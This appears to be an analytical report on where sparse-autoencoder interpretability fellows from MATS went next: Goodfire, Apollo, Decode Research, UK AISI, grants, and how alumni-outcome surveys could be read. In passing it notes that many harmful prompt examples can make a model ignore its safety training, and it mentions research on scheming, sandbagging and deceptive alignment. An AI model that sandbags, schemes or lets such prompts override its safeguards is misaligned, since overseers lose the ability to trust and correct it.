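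Sharkey's colleagues Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun also moved from Apollo to Goodfire. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* gives Goodfire as the affiliation of all three, with a note that Bushnaq and Braun did most of the work while at Apollo. Goodfire listed this research on 28 June 2025, so they had probably joined by then. Sharkey's name has no such note, which may mean that Sharkey moved first.

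The moves to Goodfire look like part of a team changing employer. At Google DeepMind, by contrast, Neel Nanda already led the team that his former fellows joined. Sharkey was at Apollo when Pearce was a fellow, and it is unclear from the public record which of them joined Goodfire first. Sharkey may have recommended Pearce, or Pearce may already have been there when Sharkey arrived.

Curt Tigges came to Goodfire from Decode Research, the nonprofit that maintains the SAE software many fellows used. In September 2026, Tigges and Braun were among the 16 people on Goodfire's team page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Tigges would have brought experience with SAEs, but gained it as a nonprofit employee, so this isn't an example of a fellow joining Goodfire.

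Mentors who move also bring fellows into contact with their new employer. Sharkey and Bushnaq now run a MATS stream from Goodfire, with one to two hours of individual meetings a week. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), has eight authors, of whom four were at Goodfire, three listed MATS and one was independent. Bart Bussmann, the SAE alumnus behind BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, was one of the three who listed MATS, so he contributed to Goodfire's research without being listed as an employee.

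The paper is about splitting up a model's weights instead of its activations, so it isn't SAE research. But according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*, the qualities the mentors look for in fellows include hands-on familiarity with methods such as SAEs and awareness of how they fail. A newcomer who had written a paper critical of SAEs would therefore still have had relevant experience in 2026.

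### Labs, universities and engineering jobs

Goodfire describes its staff as including founding members of interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, professors on leave, and engineers from companies such as Google and Palantir. It hired Nick Cammarata, for example, who had been at OpenAI. McGrath credits Cammarata with inventing automated feature labelling, which fellows later relied on. Cunningham and colleagues used OpenAI's version of it in 2023.

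Raphaël Sarfati, like Pearce, is a physicist who moved into interpretability. The Org's profile *Raphaël Sarfati* lists a PhD from Yale and research on complex systems and soft materials before Goodfire, but no SAE fellowship.

Some early employees had no background in interpretability research. Bissell spent about three years at Palantir, a data analysis company, and worked on its healthcare team. Myra Deng, the head of product, came from Two Sigma, an investment firm. Bissell said that interpretability badly needs engineers, especially at Goodfire.

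A fellow who had only trained SAEs on GPT-2 would have had a lot to learn on Goodfire's project for Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer. Rakuten wanted to find and remove private information in messages to its AI systems. Goodfire couldn't train on real customers' data, so the team used artificial examples and had to hope the results would carry over. The system had to mark the exact tokens that were private in both English and Japanese, and the way models split Japanese text into tokens caused many bugs.

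### How many staff came through MATS

The claim about MATS comes from the same podcast interview, which Latent Space published on 6 February 2026. Almost 40 minutes in, Deng recommends the programme to people who want to enter the field and says that "a lot of our full-time staff" have gone through it. Earlier in the interview, Bissell says the company has more than 40 employees.

Deng worked there from the beginning, so she was in a good position to know. But she didn't give a number, and MATS covers many subjects besides SAEs. The table compares her remark with four samples of names. The first contains the people Goodfire (2025) listed beside the research directions of its own fellowship.

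| Sample | People | Confirmed SAE alumni | Known to have come from Apollo or Decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers listed for Goodfire's fellowship, autumn 2025 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Goodfire authors of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, May 2026 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| First authors on Goodfire's research list, September 2024 to June 2026 | 27 | 1 | 2 |
| Goodfire's Hugging Face team page, September 2026 | 16 | 0 | 2 |

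Pearce is the one alumnus in both cases. Across the four samples, four people (Sharkey, Braun, Bushnaq and Tigges) are known to have come from Apollo or Decode, and at least three (McGrath, Cammarata and Sarfati) came from labs or universities. The true number from labs or universities is certainly higher, because these pages rarely describe earlier careers.

The samples have other weaknesses. The research list includes outside collaborators, such as Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, so its 27 first authors are not all staff. The Hugging Face page lists members of an online group rather than staff, and Pearce and Sharkey are both missing from it. Employees who publish little may not appear anywhere.

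Deng could easily be right even if Pearce were the only SAE alumnus, because her total would also include former fellows who studied other topics and alumni whose biographies don't mention MATS. If she is right, MATS supplied a noticeable part of Goodfire's workforce. That would be good evidence that the programme helped people find jobs, but much weaker evidence that fellows brought SAEs to the company, since Goodfire was already selling SAE-based products in 2024.

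### Goodfire's own fellowship

In autumn 2025 Goodfire advertised its own fellowship, with separate openings for researchers and research engineers. Fellows would work full-time in its San Francisco office for three months. Goodfire would pay them, cover their computing costs and give them a senior researcher to work with. Each fellow had to finish with a paper, a product or a piece of infrastructure, and exceptional ones could move into permanent research jobs. Another Goodfire advertisement, *Research Fellow, AI Interpretability*, describes a shorter version, with a project of one to two months and a possible path to a full-time role.

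These fellowships are more like a trial period than a course. Applicants to the 2025 programme didn't need a background in interpretability or experience with SAEs, but they did need strong machine learning skills and the ability to carry out a project independently. The company expected them to "hit the ground running". The suggested skills included large-scale reinforcement learning, signal processing and distributed computing. None of the named research directions was about improving SAEs.

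In the February 2026 interview, Bissell said that Eric Bigelow and Daniel Wurgaft were doing fellowships at Goodfire, and recommended a paper they had written with Ekdeep Singh Lubana, a Goodfire researcher, and others. The paper connects steering with in-context learning, in which a model picks up a behaviour from examples in its prompt. Enough harmful examples in a prompt can get a model to ignore its safety training. The team could use steering experiments to predict roughly how many examples that would take.

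Bigelow was first author on that paper, from November 2025, and Wurgaft was first author on another Goodfire study in May 2026, so both fellowships led to published research. The research list doesn't include employment status, so it doesn't show whether either of them got a permanent job. Anthropic publishes a hiring rate for its fellows, and a similar figure from Goodfire would let readers compare the two programmes.

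Company fellowships also change what MATS offers a newcomer. In 2024, someone leaving a MATS stream with an SAE paper could apply directly to Goodfire. From 2025, someone with the same background might first do a second fellowship there, and compete with experienced engineers for the place. Deng also relayed an anecdote that every new PhD student at universities suddenly wants to study interpretability. If that is even partly true, the number of applicants has been growing along with the number of jobs.

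### Investors' money and the offer from OpenAI

Goodfire could create these jobs because investors funded it long before interpretability was a large business. It announced a $50 million funding round in April 2025 and raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. By then it had more than 40 employees, and Bissell had been one of about the first ten. According to a later Goodfire job advertisement, the company has raised over $200 million in total, from backers including B Capital, Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed and Eric Schmidt.

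In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways, according to an account of the report in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

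The price was at least four times the February valuation. An employee with a hypothetical 0.1% stake in Goodfire would have held $1.25 million on paper in February and $5 million at a price of $5 billion, ignoring taxes and any new shares. The sale didn't happen, so nobody received that money. But the offer shows how much pay at a startup can differ from pay at a nonprofit, which has no shares to give its staff. It doesn't show that SAE experience in particular had become more valuable, because OpenAI was considering buying a whole company with its own platform and customers.

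The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata, an established researcher. In October 2026 Cammarata published a 26,000-word post arguing that neural networks may be much easier to understand than researchers think. One example, from an old image-recognition model, was a neuron that responds to both cars and cats. Researchers had treated such neurons as hopelessly tangled, but Cammarata argued that this one detects a V shape found in both.

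*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes several other researchers who were sceptical. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, and thought the post would mislead the public about the field's progress. Cammarata had developed this line of research on neurons at OpenAI, and it draws little on fellowship work on SAEs.

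If the sale had gone ahead, Pearce and the former Apollo researchers could have become employees of a frontier lab without applying to one. This would have raised a count of alumni at frontier labs, even though no lab had chosen them individually.

### Goodfire as an assessor inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations that would work inside OpenAI to examine its models and safeguards. Goodfire's researchers would use its platform to study the models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and to improve alignment.

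OpenAI gave Goodfire a different role from Apollo's. Apollo planned to send six people for four months and publish two reports, each with methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Goodfire's findings were mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire would also publish some as the work went on.

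Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, thought this looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", but still welcomed the extra help with interpretability. The criticism seems fair as a description of the role, because an assessor whose main readers work at the company it is assessing is closer to a consultant than to an auditor. The work can still make models safer, because the people who read the findings can change the training run. But outsiders will learn less from it than from Apollo's reports.

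Goodfire is also backed by Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, according to The Information. OpenAI's rules for assessors on conflicts of interest and cool-off periods are meant for situations like this. Neither relationship proves that a lab influences Goodfire's findings. Still, a former fellow who worked on SAEs and chooses Goodfire over a frontier lab may end up studying one lab's models for that lab's researchers, at a company partly funded by another lab.

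Ho's case for independence is that it lets Goodfire work with every lab. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Ho, presents interpretability as basic infrastructure for AI and argues that independent research across labs and types of model speeds up progress. Turning down OpenAI is consistent with that argument, because under OpenAI's ownership Goodfire would have found it much harder to get access to Anthropic's or Google's models, and its staff would have had fewer kinds of model to study.

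## Independent research, nonprofits, government and no job

MATS's most detailed follow-up of former fellows covers the 36 people in its extension from April to July 2024. About five months after the extension ended, MATS asked them what they were doing, and 18 answered. Six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes and three had no paid work. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab and then did. These fellows had worked on many AI safety topics, and the results don't show how many had studied sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

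### What 18 answers can show

MATS published most of the results as percentages. The table converts them into people.

| Situation in December 2024 | Published share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% | 6 |
| PhD | 22% | 4 |
| Established organisation | 6% or about 17% | 1 or 3 |
| No paid work | 17% | 3 |
| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 6% | 1 |
| Co-founded an organisation | – | 1 |

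MATS's summary lists 6% of respondents at technical safety organisations, but a later passage lists about 17% at established organisations. The higher figure brings the total to 18 people, while the lower one leaves two unaccounted for, possibly because it excludes jobs outside safety research. One fellow, for example, joined a frontier lab in a technical job unrelated to safety.

Only 18 fellows answered, so each accounts for almost six percentage points. Even if they were a random half of the cohort, finding three without work would be consistent with anything from 3 to about 12 in the whole cohort. But fellows chose whether to respond, and those without work may have been less willing to answer, or may have had more time to.

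Almost all of the 16 fellows in an earlier exit survey listed joining an existing safety organisation as their first or second choice. MATS could match only a few plans to outcomes. One fellow founded an organisation as planned, two entered or continued a PhD, and one got a job at a safety organisation, which "probably only happened because of MATS". Several others had tried and failed to join frontier labs.

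MATS considered the three cases of fellows without work a partial failure of its support for people leaving the programme. It said fellows commonly had difficulty because they had few backup plans, struggled to move from supervised research to industry, or lacked skills and experience.

### Mentors' ratings and the number of jobs

Halfway through the main programme, MATS asked mentors what each fellow in the same intake "could achieve in the next year if they wanted to". The mentors judged that 23 fellows (41%) could get a job offer from a lab's safety team and that nine could found a new safety organisation.

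The 41% is a rating of ability. A hiring forecast would also have to account for how many jobs the labs would advertise, who else would apply and whether the fellow wanted to work there. Suppose the labs had three openings and the mentors correctly judged all 23 fellows good enough for any of them. At least 20 fellows would still not get one of those jobs.

The gap between the ratings and the follow-up therefore suggests a shortage of jobs. There were only about 50 mechanistic interpretability jobs anywhere, by Anthropic's estimate, so 23 people from one MATS cohort would have been a lot of applicants for the few vacancies. MATS itself referred to a gap between the number of safety positions and interested researchers, and noted that fewer mentors had hired their fellows immediately after this programme than after the previous one.

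Other factors could explain part of the gap. Mentors may have been too generous, and their year wasn't quite over by December. The follow-up would have missed anyone a lab hired straight after the main programme, because they wouldn't have needed the extension. Between 30% and 50% of exit survey respondents also raised concerns about visas or location, which the mentors' ratings of ability may not have covered.

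A shortage of employers still seemed to be a problem two years later. In August 2026 the grantmaker EA Funds wrote that the field had plenty of fellowships and courses but much less support for starting new organisations. EA Funds was raising money for new projects at the time, so it had a reason to emphasise this. But its claim is consistent with the 2024 results, in which only one of 18 people had created an organisation that could hire others.

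### Joseph Bloom, Johnny Lin and Decode Research

That organisation was Decode Research, the nonprofit behind Neuronpedia and SAE Lens. MATS doesn't name the founder in its follow-up, but Joseph Bloom fits the description. According to MATS's *Joseph Bloom*, he was in the winter 2023–24 cohort, from which the extension drew its fellows. MATS also credits a fellow from summer 2024 with co-founding Decode. This is probably the same person listed under the wrong cohort, in which case adding up the cohorts' achievements would count one founder twice.

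Bloom had already taken the ARENA course and done independent interpretability research. By April 2025, Bloom's online profile described a new job running the White Box Evaluations team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). That team mainly used mechanistic interpretability to study deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

Bloom started with software for one interpretability method, and by November 2026 was running AISI's Model Transparency team, which works on AI oversight more broadly. According to Bloom's own profile, *Joseph Bloom*, the team studies how people can monitor and audit AI systems and detect scheming. It has published research on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, and it tested OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol before release. In May 2026 UK AISI published a Model Transparency report on whether AI systems will become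 harder to oversee.

Bloom argued that being in government gives AISI better incentives than a lab. Bloom said that its staff can't have significant conflicts of interest, and that many of its senior people could work at a frontier lab but choose not to, so they have little reason to please one. The argument is plausible, but Bloom made it while recruiting for the team. Bloom also conceded that junior staff might still hope for a lab job, so for some people a government post may be a step towards one.

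Bloom also said the work could help governments that are willing to regulate AI learn which rules are effective. If governments aren't willing, AISI can still put some pressure on labs to improve by testing their safeguards and pointing out flaws in their safety arguments. Neither approach requires AISI to train a frontier model, so someone with experience examining other people's models can contribute.

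Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who had founded a privacy startup, came to Decode without a known fellowship. In 2023 Lin started Neuronpedia as a game in which volunteers suggested explanations for neurons in GPT-2 small. Lin's self-description at the time was "by no means an expert in mechanistic interpretability". The project's first funding on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, was a $2,500 grant, according to the profile *Johnny Lin*. The Long-Term Future Fund later supported the project.

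Working with Bloom helped change the project from a game to a tool for researchers. Lin contributed software engineering, and Bloom contributed research experience and trained SAEs, which they uploaded to produce about 295,000 pages describing individual features. The fellowship was useful to the project even though only one of them had been a fellow.

Decode remained dependent on a few people. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) names Lin as its primary contributor, and Ashgro is its fiscal sponsor. After Bloom went to AISI, Decode's main researcher, Curt Tigges, also left and later worked at Goodfire. Neel Nanda then asked David Chanin to apply for money to work on SAE Lens and other Decode projects, and funded the whole request. In a comment on Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects*, he wrote that Chanin's research expertise would complement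 Lin's engineering.

Labs also contribute to this nonprofit work. Neuronpedia lists Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and others as supporters, and hosts tools and data from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Researchers outside the labs can use all of these, which spreads the labs' work as well as the fellows'. But if the labs stopped releasing open tools, Neuronpedia would have less to offer.

### Adam Karvonen's and David Chanin's repeated fellowships

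Adam Karvonen worked as a research engineer at Galois, a software company, until February 2024, and joined Nanda's MATS stream that April. Karvonen's CV then lists a one-year grant for independent research. Between September 2024 and January 2025, Karvonen also worked as a consultant and used SAE steering to stop a startup's model from writing unwanted kinds of code. By October 2025, Karvonen was back at MATS with Owain Evans as mentor.

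The second stream led to a different research topic, activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. MATS lists Karvonen as the fellow on a paper about them. An SAE gives a researcher a list of features to interpret, whereas an activation oracle gives a written answer. A 2026 paper that MATS attributes to two newer fellows, and that Karvonen and Nanda co-authored, identifies hallucination and vagueness as important problems with these answers.

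Karvonen (2026) describes co-mentoring that later project with Nanda. Karvonen went from fellow to grant holder, back to fellow and then to co-mentor in about two years. None of the jobs on the October 2025 CV was at a frontier lab, but *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game* argues that the work on activation oracles led to later results at one.

Chanin also did more than one fellowship but kept studying SAEs, moving from a LASR Labs project on feature absorption to a MATS extension. One paper from this period challenges the habit of treating the average number of active features as a free choice. With the wrong number, an SAE learns the wrong features, even if it looks acceptable on the usual plot of sparsity against reconstruction.

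Chanin also helped to maintain the tools. In the extension, Chanin wrote about adding Anthropic's method for training JumpReLU SAEs to SAE Lens, because the company had described the method without publishing sample code. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna were still reporting updates to Neuronpedia and its software in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. Neuronpedia also hosts SAEs that Chanin trained for several newer open models. A lab team might have little reason to spend time on such work, since its own staff already have the code.

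Some SAE alumni are at universities. Durham University listed Patrick Leask as a postgraduate student in computer science in August 2026, two years after the MATS cohort in which Leask worked on BatchTopK. A PhD offers several years of relative stability, but it isn't always a new position. MATS counted continuing a PhD as a successful outcome in its follow-up, so some of the four people in that group may have returned to PhDs they had already started.

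### The authors of the 2023 paper

The 2023 SAE paper had five authors. Hoagy Cunningham later joined Anthropic, and Lee Sharkey moved from Apollo Research to Goodfire. It is unclear what Robert Huben did next.

Aidan Ewart became a MATS fellow in January 2024, after the SAE paper had come out, and worked on training methods that make models harder to attack. On this evidence, Ewart isn't an SAE alumnus as defined here, because the SAE research came before the fellowship, which was about something else. According to Coefficient Giving's *Aidan Ewart*, Ewart was later an Anthropic fellow and in January 2026 joined Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, to work on technical AI safety.

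Logan Riggs, who also publishes as Logan Smith, continued as an independent researcher. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, report that the Long-Term Future Fund had paid Riggs $40,000 every six months for two years. The fund had also supported Riggs's co-author Cunningham for the same SAE work, though the two ended up in very different positions.

In a later profile, *Logan Riggs Smith*, Riggs describes working on tensor networks, a model design that Riggs considers easier to interpret and about as capable. Riggs's goal is still "ambitious mech interp", roughly the full reverse engineering that Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up as its main aim. An independent researcher can keep pursuing such a goal after a lab team drops it, as long as someone funds the work.

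The fund's managers heard conflicting opinions about the SAE research they had paid for. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, thought that SAE research by independent researchers and Anthropic was among the most meaningful progress of 2023. Zhang also believed that Anthropic had later hired some of the fund's SAE grantees. But a senior figure in AI safety objected that Anthropic's work was much more valuable because only Anthropic's evidence was strong enough for others to build on. This seems too harsh, since independent researchers did build on the 2023 paper. Still, work can help its author get a job even if experts disagree about its scientific value.

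### How independent research is paid for

Independent researchers usually live on fixed-term grants, often for six months. Riggs's payments came to about $6,700 a month. Before joining DeepMind, Arthur Conmy received $52,000 for six months of interpretability research with Nanda. MATS fellows received $4,800 a month in winter 2023–24, plus housing, food and an office, all of which a grant holder may have to pay for.

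Getting a grant became harder as more fellows needed one. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37.4% of applications in an earlier period (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023), but 159 of 825, or 19.3%, from May 2023 to March 2024. The fund had less money for much of that later period, and it raised its standard for mechanistic interpretability because other organisations were now funding and hiring people in the subject.

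MATS fellows had an advantage here. Of those who applied for the 2024 extension, 71% got money. MATS had designed its research plan assignment around the fund's application form. When the programme began, 69% of fellows felt unconfident about submitting a proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident. Better applications probably explain only part of the difference, because MATS had already selected these fellows from a large pool and their mentors could vouch for them.

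Smaller grants can come from individual experts. Manifund gives each of its "regrantors", who include Nanda, a budget of at least $100,000 to distribute, usually in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Payments from one account on Manifund included $15,000 for interpretability research from February to June and $5,400 for another project in spring 2026. An expert can make such grants quickly and judge unusual work well. But when mentors are also funders, a fellow can depend on the same person for both a reference and the next grant.

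Decode also received money this way for computing. In *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, on Manifund, it asked for a fixed amount to generate descriptions of features in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs. About 20% of the descriptions were already finished. This kind of grant pays for something other researchers can use, but doesn't give anyone a lasting salary.

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund decided to close it in August 2026. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that many other funders had entered the field and that the managers wanted to work on other projects. Some of the grants the lead manager was most excited about, including some to individuals, had also caused legal difficulties for the charity that housed the fund.

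Its successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, still accepts applications from individuals and typically offers $10,000 to $150,000. It started with about $1 million, enough for 25 grants of $40,000, the size of Riggs's six-month stipend. The old fund planned to spend about $2.8 million more on existing applications and other projects, so support didn't stop at once.

A second fellowship can therefore be a practical way to continue doing research. It provides an income, a mentor, computing power and colleagues, while a grant may cover only the income. In the 2024 exit survey, some fellows weren't sure whether to wait for a specific opening at a frontier lab, commit to a three- or four-year PhD, or join MATS again as their "best, realistic option".

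### Freedom and insecurity

Fellows valued the independence of the extension, which all of them said gave them more autonomy and research time than the main programme. About three quarters published something, such as a paper, a post or code. Some fellows felt isolated, and former fellows advised newcomers to look for collaborators early, even if it meant "awkwardly walking up to them".

In 2023, when Neuronpedia was an independent project with only small grants, Lin said it was more exciting than any previous project and wanted to work on it full time for as long as possible. Lin had also begun to think it might need more than one person.

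Most fellows who considered independent research in 2024 worried about its stability. They mentioned the cost of computing, dependence on grants and the personal and professional risks of trying to enter AI safety. Foreign researchers had less choice about where to go. The UK allowed them to do independent research in London for up to six months, while the US typically limited visits to three.

Money also affects who can stay independent while waiting for a better post. When MATS asked earlier alumni what stipend they would have accepted for the programme, the average answer was $2,160 a month, and 35% said they would have taken part for free. Some mentioned savings, other funding or a job to return to. MATS asked only people who had taken part, so the answers don't show how many others couldn't afford to. EA Funds warned in 2026 that people who can't get funding in time may choose a PhD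 or a more secure job instead.

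## How many alumni reached the labs, and what the fellowship changed

Nobody has published a count of sparse autoencoder (SAE) alumni at frontier labs. The closest figure comes from Neel Nanda, who wrote in August 2025 that he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years. Seven of them (14%) were doing interpretability research at frontier labs, and two more led research teams at the UK AI Security Institute. Other totals cover more people, but most count everyone who works on AI safety, whoever their employer is. No fellowship has published a comparison of its alumni with similar people who didn't get a place, so estimates of how the fellowships affected these careers still rest mostly on judgement.

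### Seven of Nanda's fifty

The 14% is for one highly selective stream, and some of its members, such as Arthur Conmy and Josh Engels, were already well published. If both were among the seven, leaving them out gives five of 48, or about 10%. But the 50 may include the eight fellows from summer 2025, who had barely had time to look for work. Without those eight, the share would be seven of 42, or 17%.

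The seven people Nanda mentioned are interpretability researchers, but they may not all have studied sparse autoencoders as fellows. He named only Conmy as an example. Of his former fellows whose names appear on the labs' papers, only Engels is confirmed to have worked on sparse autoencoders during the fellowship.

There is no newer count of alumni at labs. MATS now says Nanda has worked with about 60 fellows, while his biography on the same page says he has about 50 alumni, and neither passage gives the number at labs. The earlier count of seven may be out of date, since Conmy moved to Anthropic in 2026 and may no longer work on interpretability.

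### What the 2024 survey can support

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It got 72 responses, a 46% response rate, which implies about 157 alumni in all. Thirty-five respondents had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, and 21 did alignment research independently. Together they make up the 78% of respondents that MATS reported as working on alignment.

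The work of the other 85 or so alumni is unknown. The true share working on alignment was therefore between 36% (56 of 157, if none of them did) and 90% (141 of 157, if all of them did). The same calculation gives very wide ranges for the narrower categories.

| Current work | Respondents | Share of all alumni if no non-respondent did it | Share if every non-respondent did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alignment work | 56 (78%) | 36% | 90% |
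| Job or internship in alignment or control | 35 (49%) | 22% | 76% |
| Job or internship in AI capabilities | 1 (1.4%) | 0.6% | 55% |

Alumni who had left AI safety probably had less reason to answer the survey, so the true share working on alignment is likely somewhat below 78%. We can't tell from the survey how far below.

The survey also doesn't show how many alumni were at labs, because people on labs' safety teams and people at nonprofits generally chose the same category, "alignment/control". When a reader asked for separate figures for the labs, MATS replied that it was looking up each person's employer and would publish the results later. The survey was also too early to include most SAE alumni, because the last cohort it covered finished around the time the first fellowship paper on SAEs came out.

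### The 80% and 75% claims

MATS's later advertisements have higher and simpler numbers. For the cohort that began in January 2026, MATS said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. They included more than 200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research "and more". That total doesn't show how many worked at the labs, because it combines three of them with a government body and several nonprofits. In its call for the next cohort, in summer 2026, MATS repeated the figure of about 80% but no longer limited it to people who had graduated before 2025.

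By autumn 2026, MATS was advertising that 75% of alumni from before 2026 worked in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". The earlier figure was five percentage points higher, but it didn't include people who graduated in 2025, who have had less time to find a job. For example, if 80% of 300 older alumni and 65% of 150 newer ones worked in the field, the overall figure would be 75% even if nobody had left. The two figures also use different names for the category. MATS doesn't explain how it produced either figure, so it's unclear whether someone looked up every alumnus or relied on those who replied to a survey.

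Both numbers are consistent with the 2024 survey. Based on them, most MATS alumni probably stay in AI safety in some form, but the numbers don't show how many SAE fellows a lab hired.

### Clay's 647 profiles

Christopher Clay went through 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine programmes, 218 of them from MATS. This avoids the problem of people who don't answer surveys. When asked, he estimated that 4.5%, or about 30 people, worked at frontier labs, not counting anyone explicitly on a safety team.

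So the 4.5% leaves out most of the people this question is about, because a lab's interpretability researchers would usually count as safety staff. Clay also asked readers to treat the results as a rough guide. Clay extracted the data with AI tools and judged by eye who worked in AI safety, so someone with a vague job title such as "member of technical staff" could easily be misclassified.

The nine programmes included several for policy and one for journalism, whose fellows had less reason to join a lab's technical staff, so the rate among MATS fellows could be higher. But even if all 30 or so people had come from MATS, they would be about 13% of the MATS profiles.

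Adding up programmes' successes can also count the same person twice. In Clay's data, 139 of the 647 people had done at least one other fellowship, including 45 of the 218 from MATS. If one of them gets a job at Anthropic, two programmes can each report the hire.

### Why the 2025 survey's lab figures are unusable

The analysis of MATS's alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 has a column for frontier labs, which appears to show how many alumni reached them. MATS gives shares between 50% and 100% for nine groups of alumni, which amount to about 86 of 106 respondents, or 81%.

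The column next to it lists about 101 of the same 106 people at an AI safety organisation. At least 81 people would have to be in both columns. This is possible if the analysis counts a lab's safety team as a safety organisation, but it leaves only 20 respondents for all nonprofits, government bodies, universities and independent projects combined. MATS's other records show far more alumni in such places. For instance, the follow-up in *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a frontier lab and did.

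The analysis's written summary and table also disagree. The summary puts 50% to "80%+" of respondents at a safety nonprofit or company, while the table puts 83% to 100% at a safety organisation. The summary's range fits the frontier-lab column better, so someone may have swapped or mislabelled the columns. Missing answers can't explain the high numbers, because the analysis counted a blank as "no". MATS recommends treating the survey as an upper bound. The frontier-lab column shouldn't go into any estimate of lab hiring until someone checks it against the original answers.

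### Comparing fellows with people who nearly got in

Measuring the fellowship's counterfactual effect requires comparing fellows with similar people who didn't do it. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) looked for such comparisons at 17 programmes, including MATS, LASR Labs, ARENA and the Anthropic Fellows Program, and found that none had published one. Only two of the 17 gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. MATS was among the most open of the programmes.

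Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. Since selection is noisy, the two groups should be about equally good. One senior researcher reviewed early ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers and found that the two who did best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". Suppose that 18 months later, 70% of the people just above the line and 55% of those just below it work in AI safety. The fellowship's effect on people near the line would then be about 15 percentage points, even though the programme could accurately advertise the 70% figure. Most of the outcomes are public, so the study wouldn't need another survey. The programmes would, however, need consent or another legal basis for using old application scores.

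At MATS, comparing applicants just above and just below the score cut-off wouldn't show what the fellowship changed. In summer 2026, the 600 or so applicants with the best scores went on to the mentors, who almost never ranked people from the bottom of that group. An applicant just above the cut-off therefore had hardly more chance of a place than one just below it. A better comparison would be between the roughly 120 people who got offers and the 63 or so on the waiting list. But if the outcome rates were 70% for those with offers and 55% for those on the waiting list, the margin of error on the difference would be about 15 points either way, so a real effect of that size could be mistaken for chance. Each cohort has only a handful of SAE fellows, so estimating the effect for them separately would require combining many years or programmes.

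About 24 people per round finish the online phase of Nanda's stream but don't get one of the eight places. They aren't a clean comparison group either, because some of them found another MATS mentor or wrote a paper with Nanda's help, so comparing them with the people who got places would understate the effect of the whole programme. Nanda reports that the median participant considers the online phase 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would have done instead, but this is again the participants' own estimate.

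A near-miss study also measures the fellowship's effect only on applicants near the admission cutoff. It would miss any benefit to the strongest fellows, who may gain more from a good mentor but are also the most likely to get a lab job without one.

### Earlier and later admission

Another option is to compare people who got in at different times. If two similar applicants apply in 2024 and one gets in a year before the other, comparing their careers during that year would show the effect of early admission. There should be enough candidates, since MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. But the form didn't ask when they had applied, so someone would have to match them with older records. People who keep applying may also be unusually persistent, or may have improved a lot between applications.

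This comparison would fit how MATS describes its work. In comments collected on the forum profile *Ryan Kidd*, its chief executive says that MATS focuses more on speeding up careers than on converting people to AI safety. He adds that many of the applicants MATS rejects are already very capable researchers or engineers. Without MATS, he thinks, a fellow would realistically apply for a grant, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails.

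If Kidd is right, headcounts are a poor measure of the fellowship's effect. A fellow who joins a lab in 2024 instead of 2025 has gained a year, but a count of lab staff in 2026 would be the same either way. The time from application to first job would be a better measure.

The most reliable way to measure what the fellowship changed would be a lottery among applicants of about equal quality. Kidd objected when a commenter suggested one. He thinks AI may reach human level within a few years, and that even slightly weaker fellows could waste the best mentors' time. This is a real concern if mentors can identify the best applicants, but they probably can't do so very well near the cut-off. Kidd also says that Coefficient Giving, one of MATS's funders, has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times, but the funder hasn't published the results.

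### What employers could add

Thomas-Walters points out that a hire adds to the field only if the fellow wouldn't have got there anyway and the employer wouldn't have found someone equally good. Even a perfect comparison of applicants would test only the first condition, and none of the 17 programmes has published anything on the second. A lab could provide that evidence fairly easily by recording who else was on the shortlist and what it would have done if the alumnus hadn't applied.

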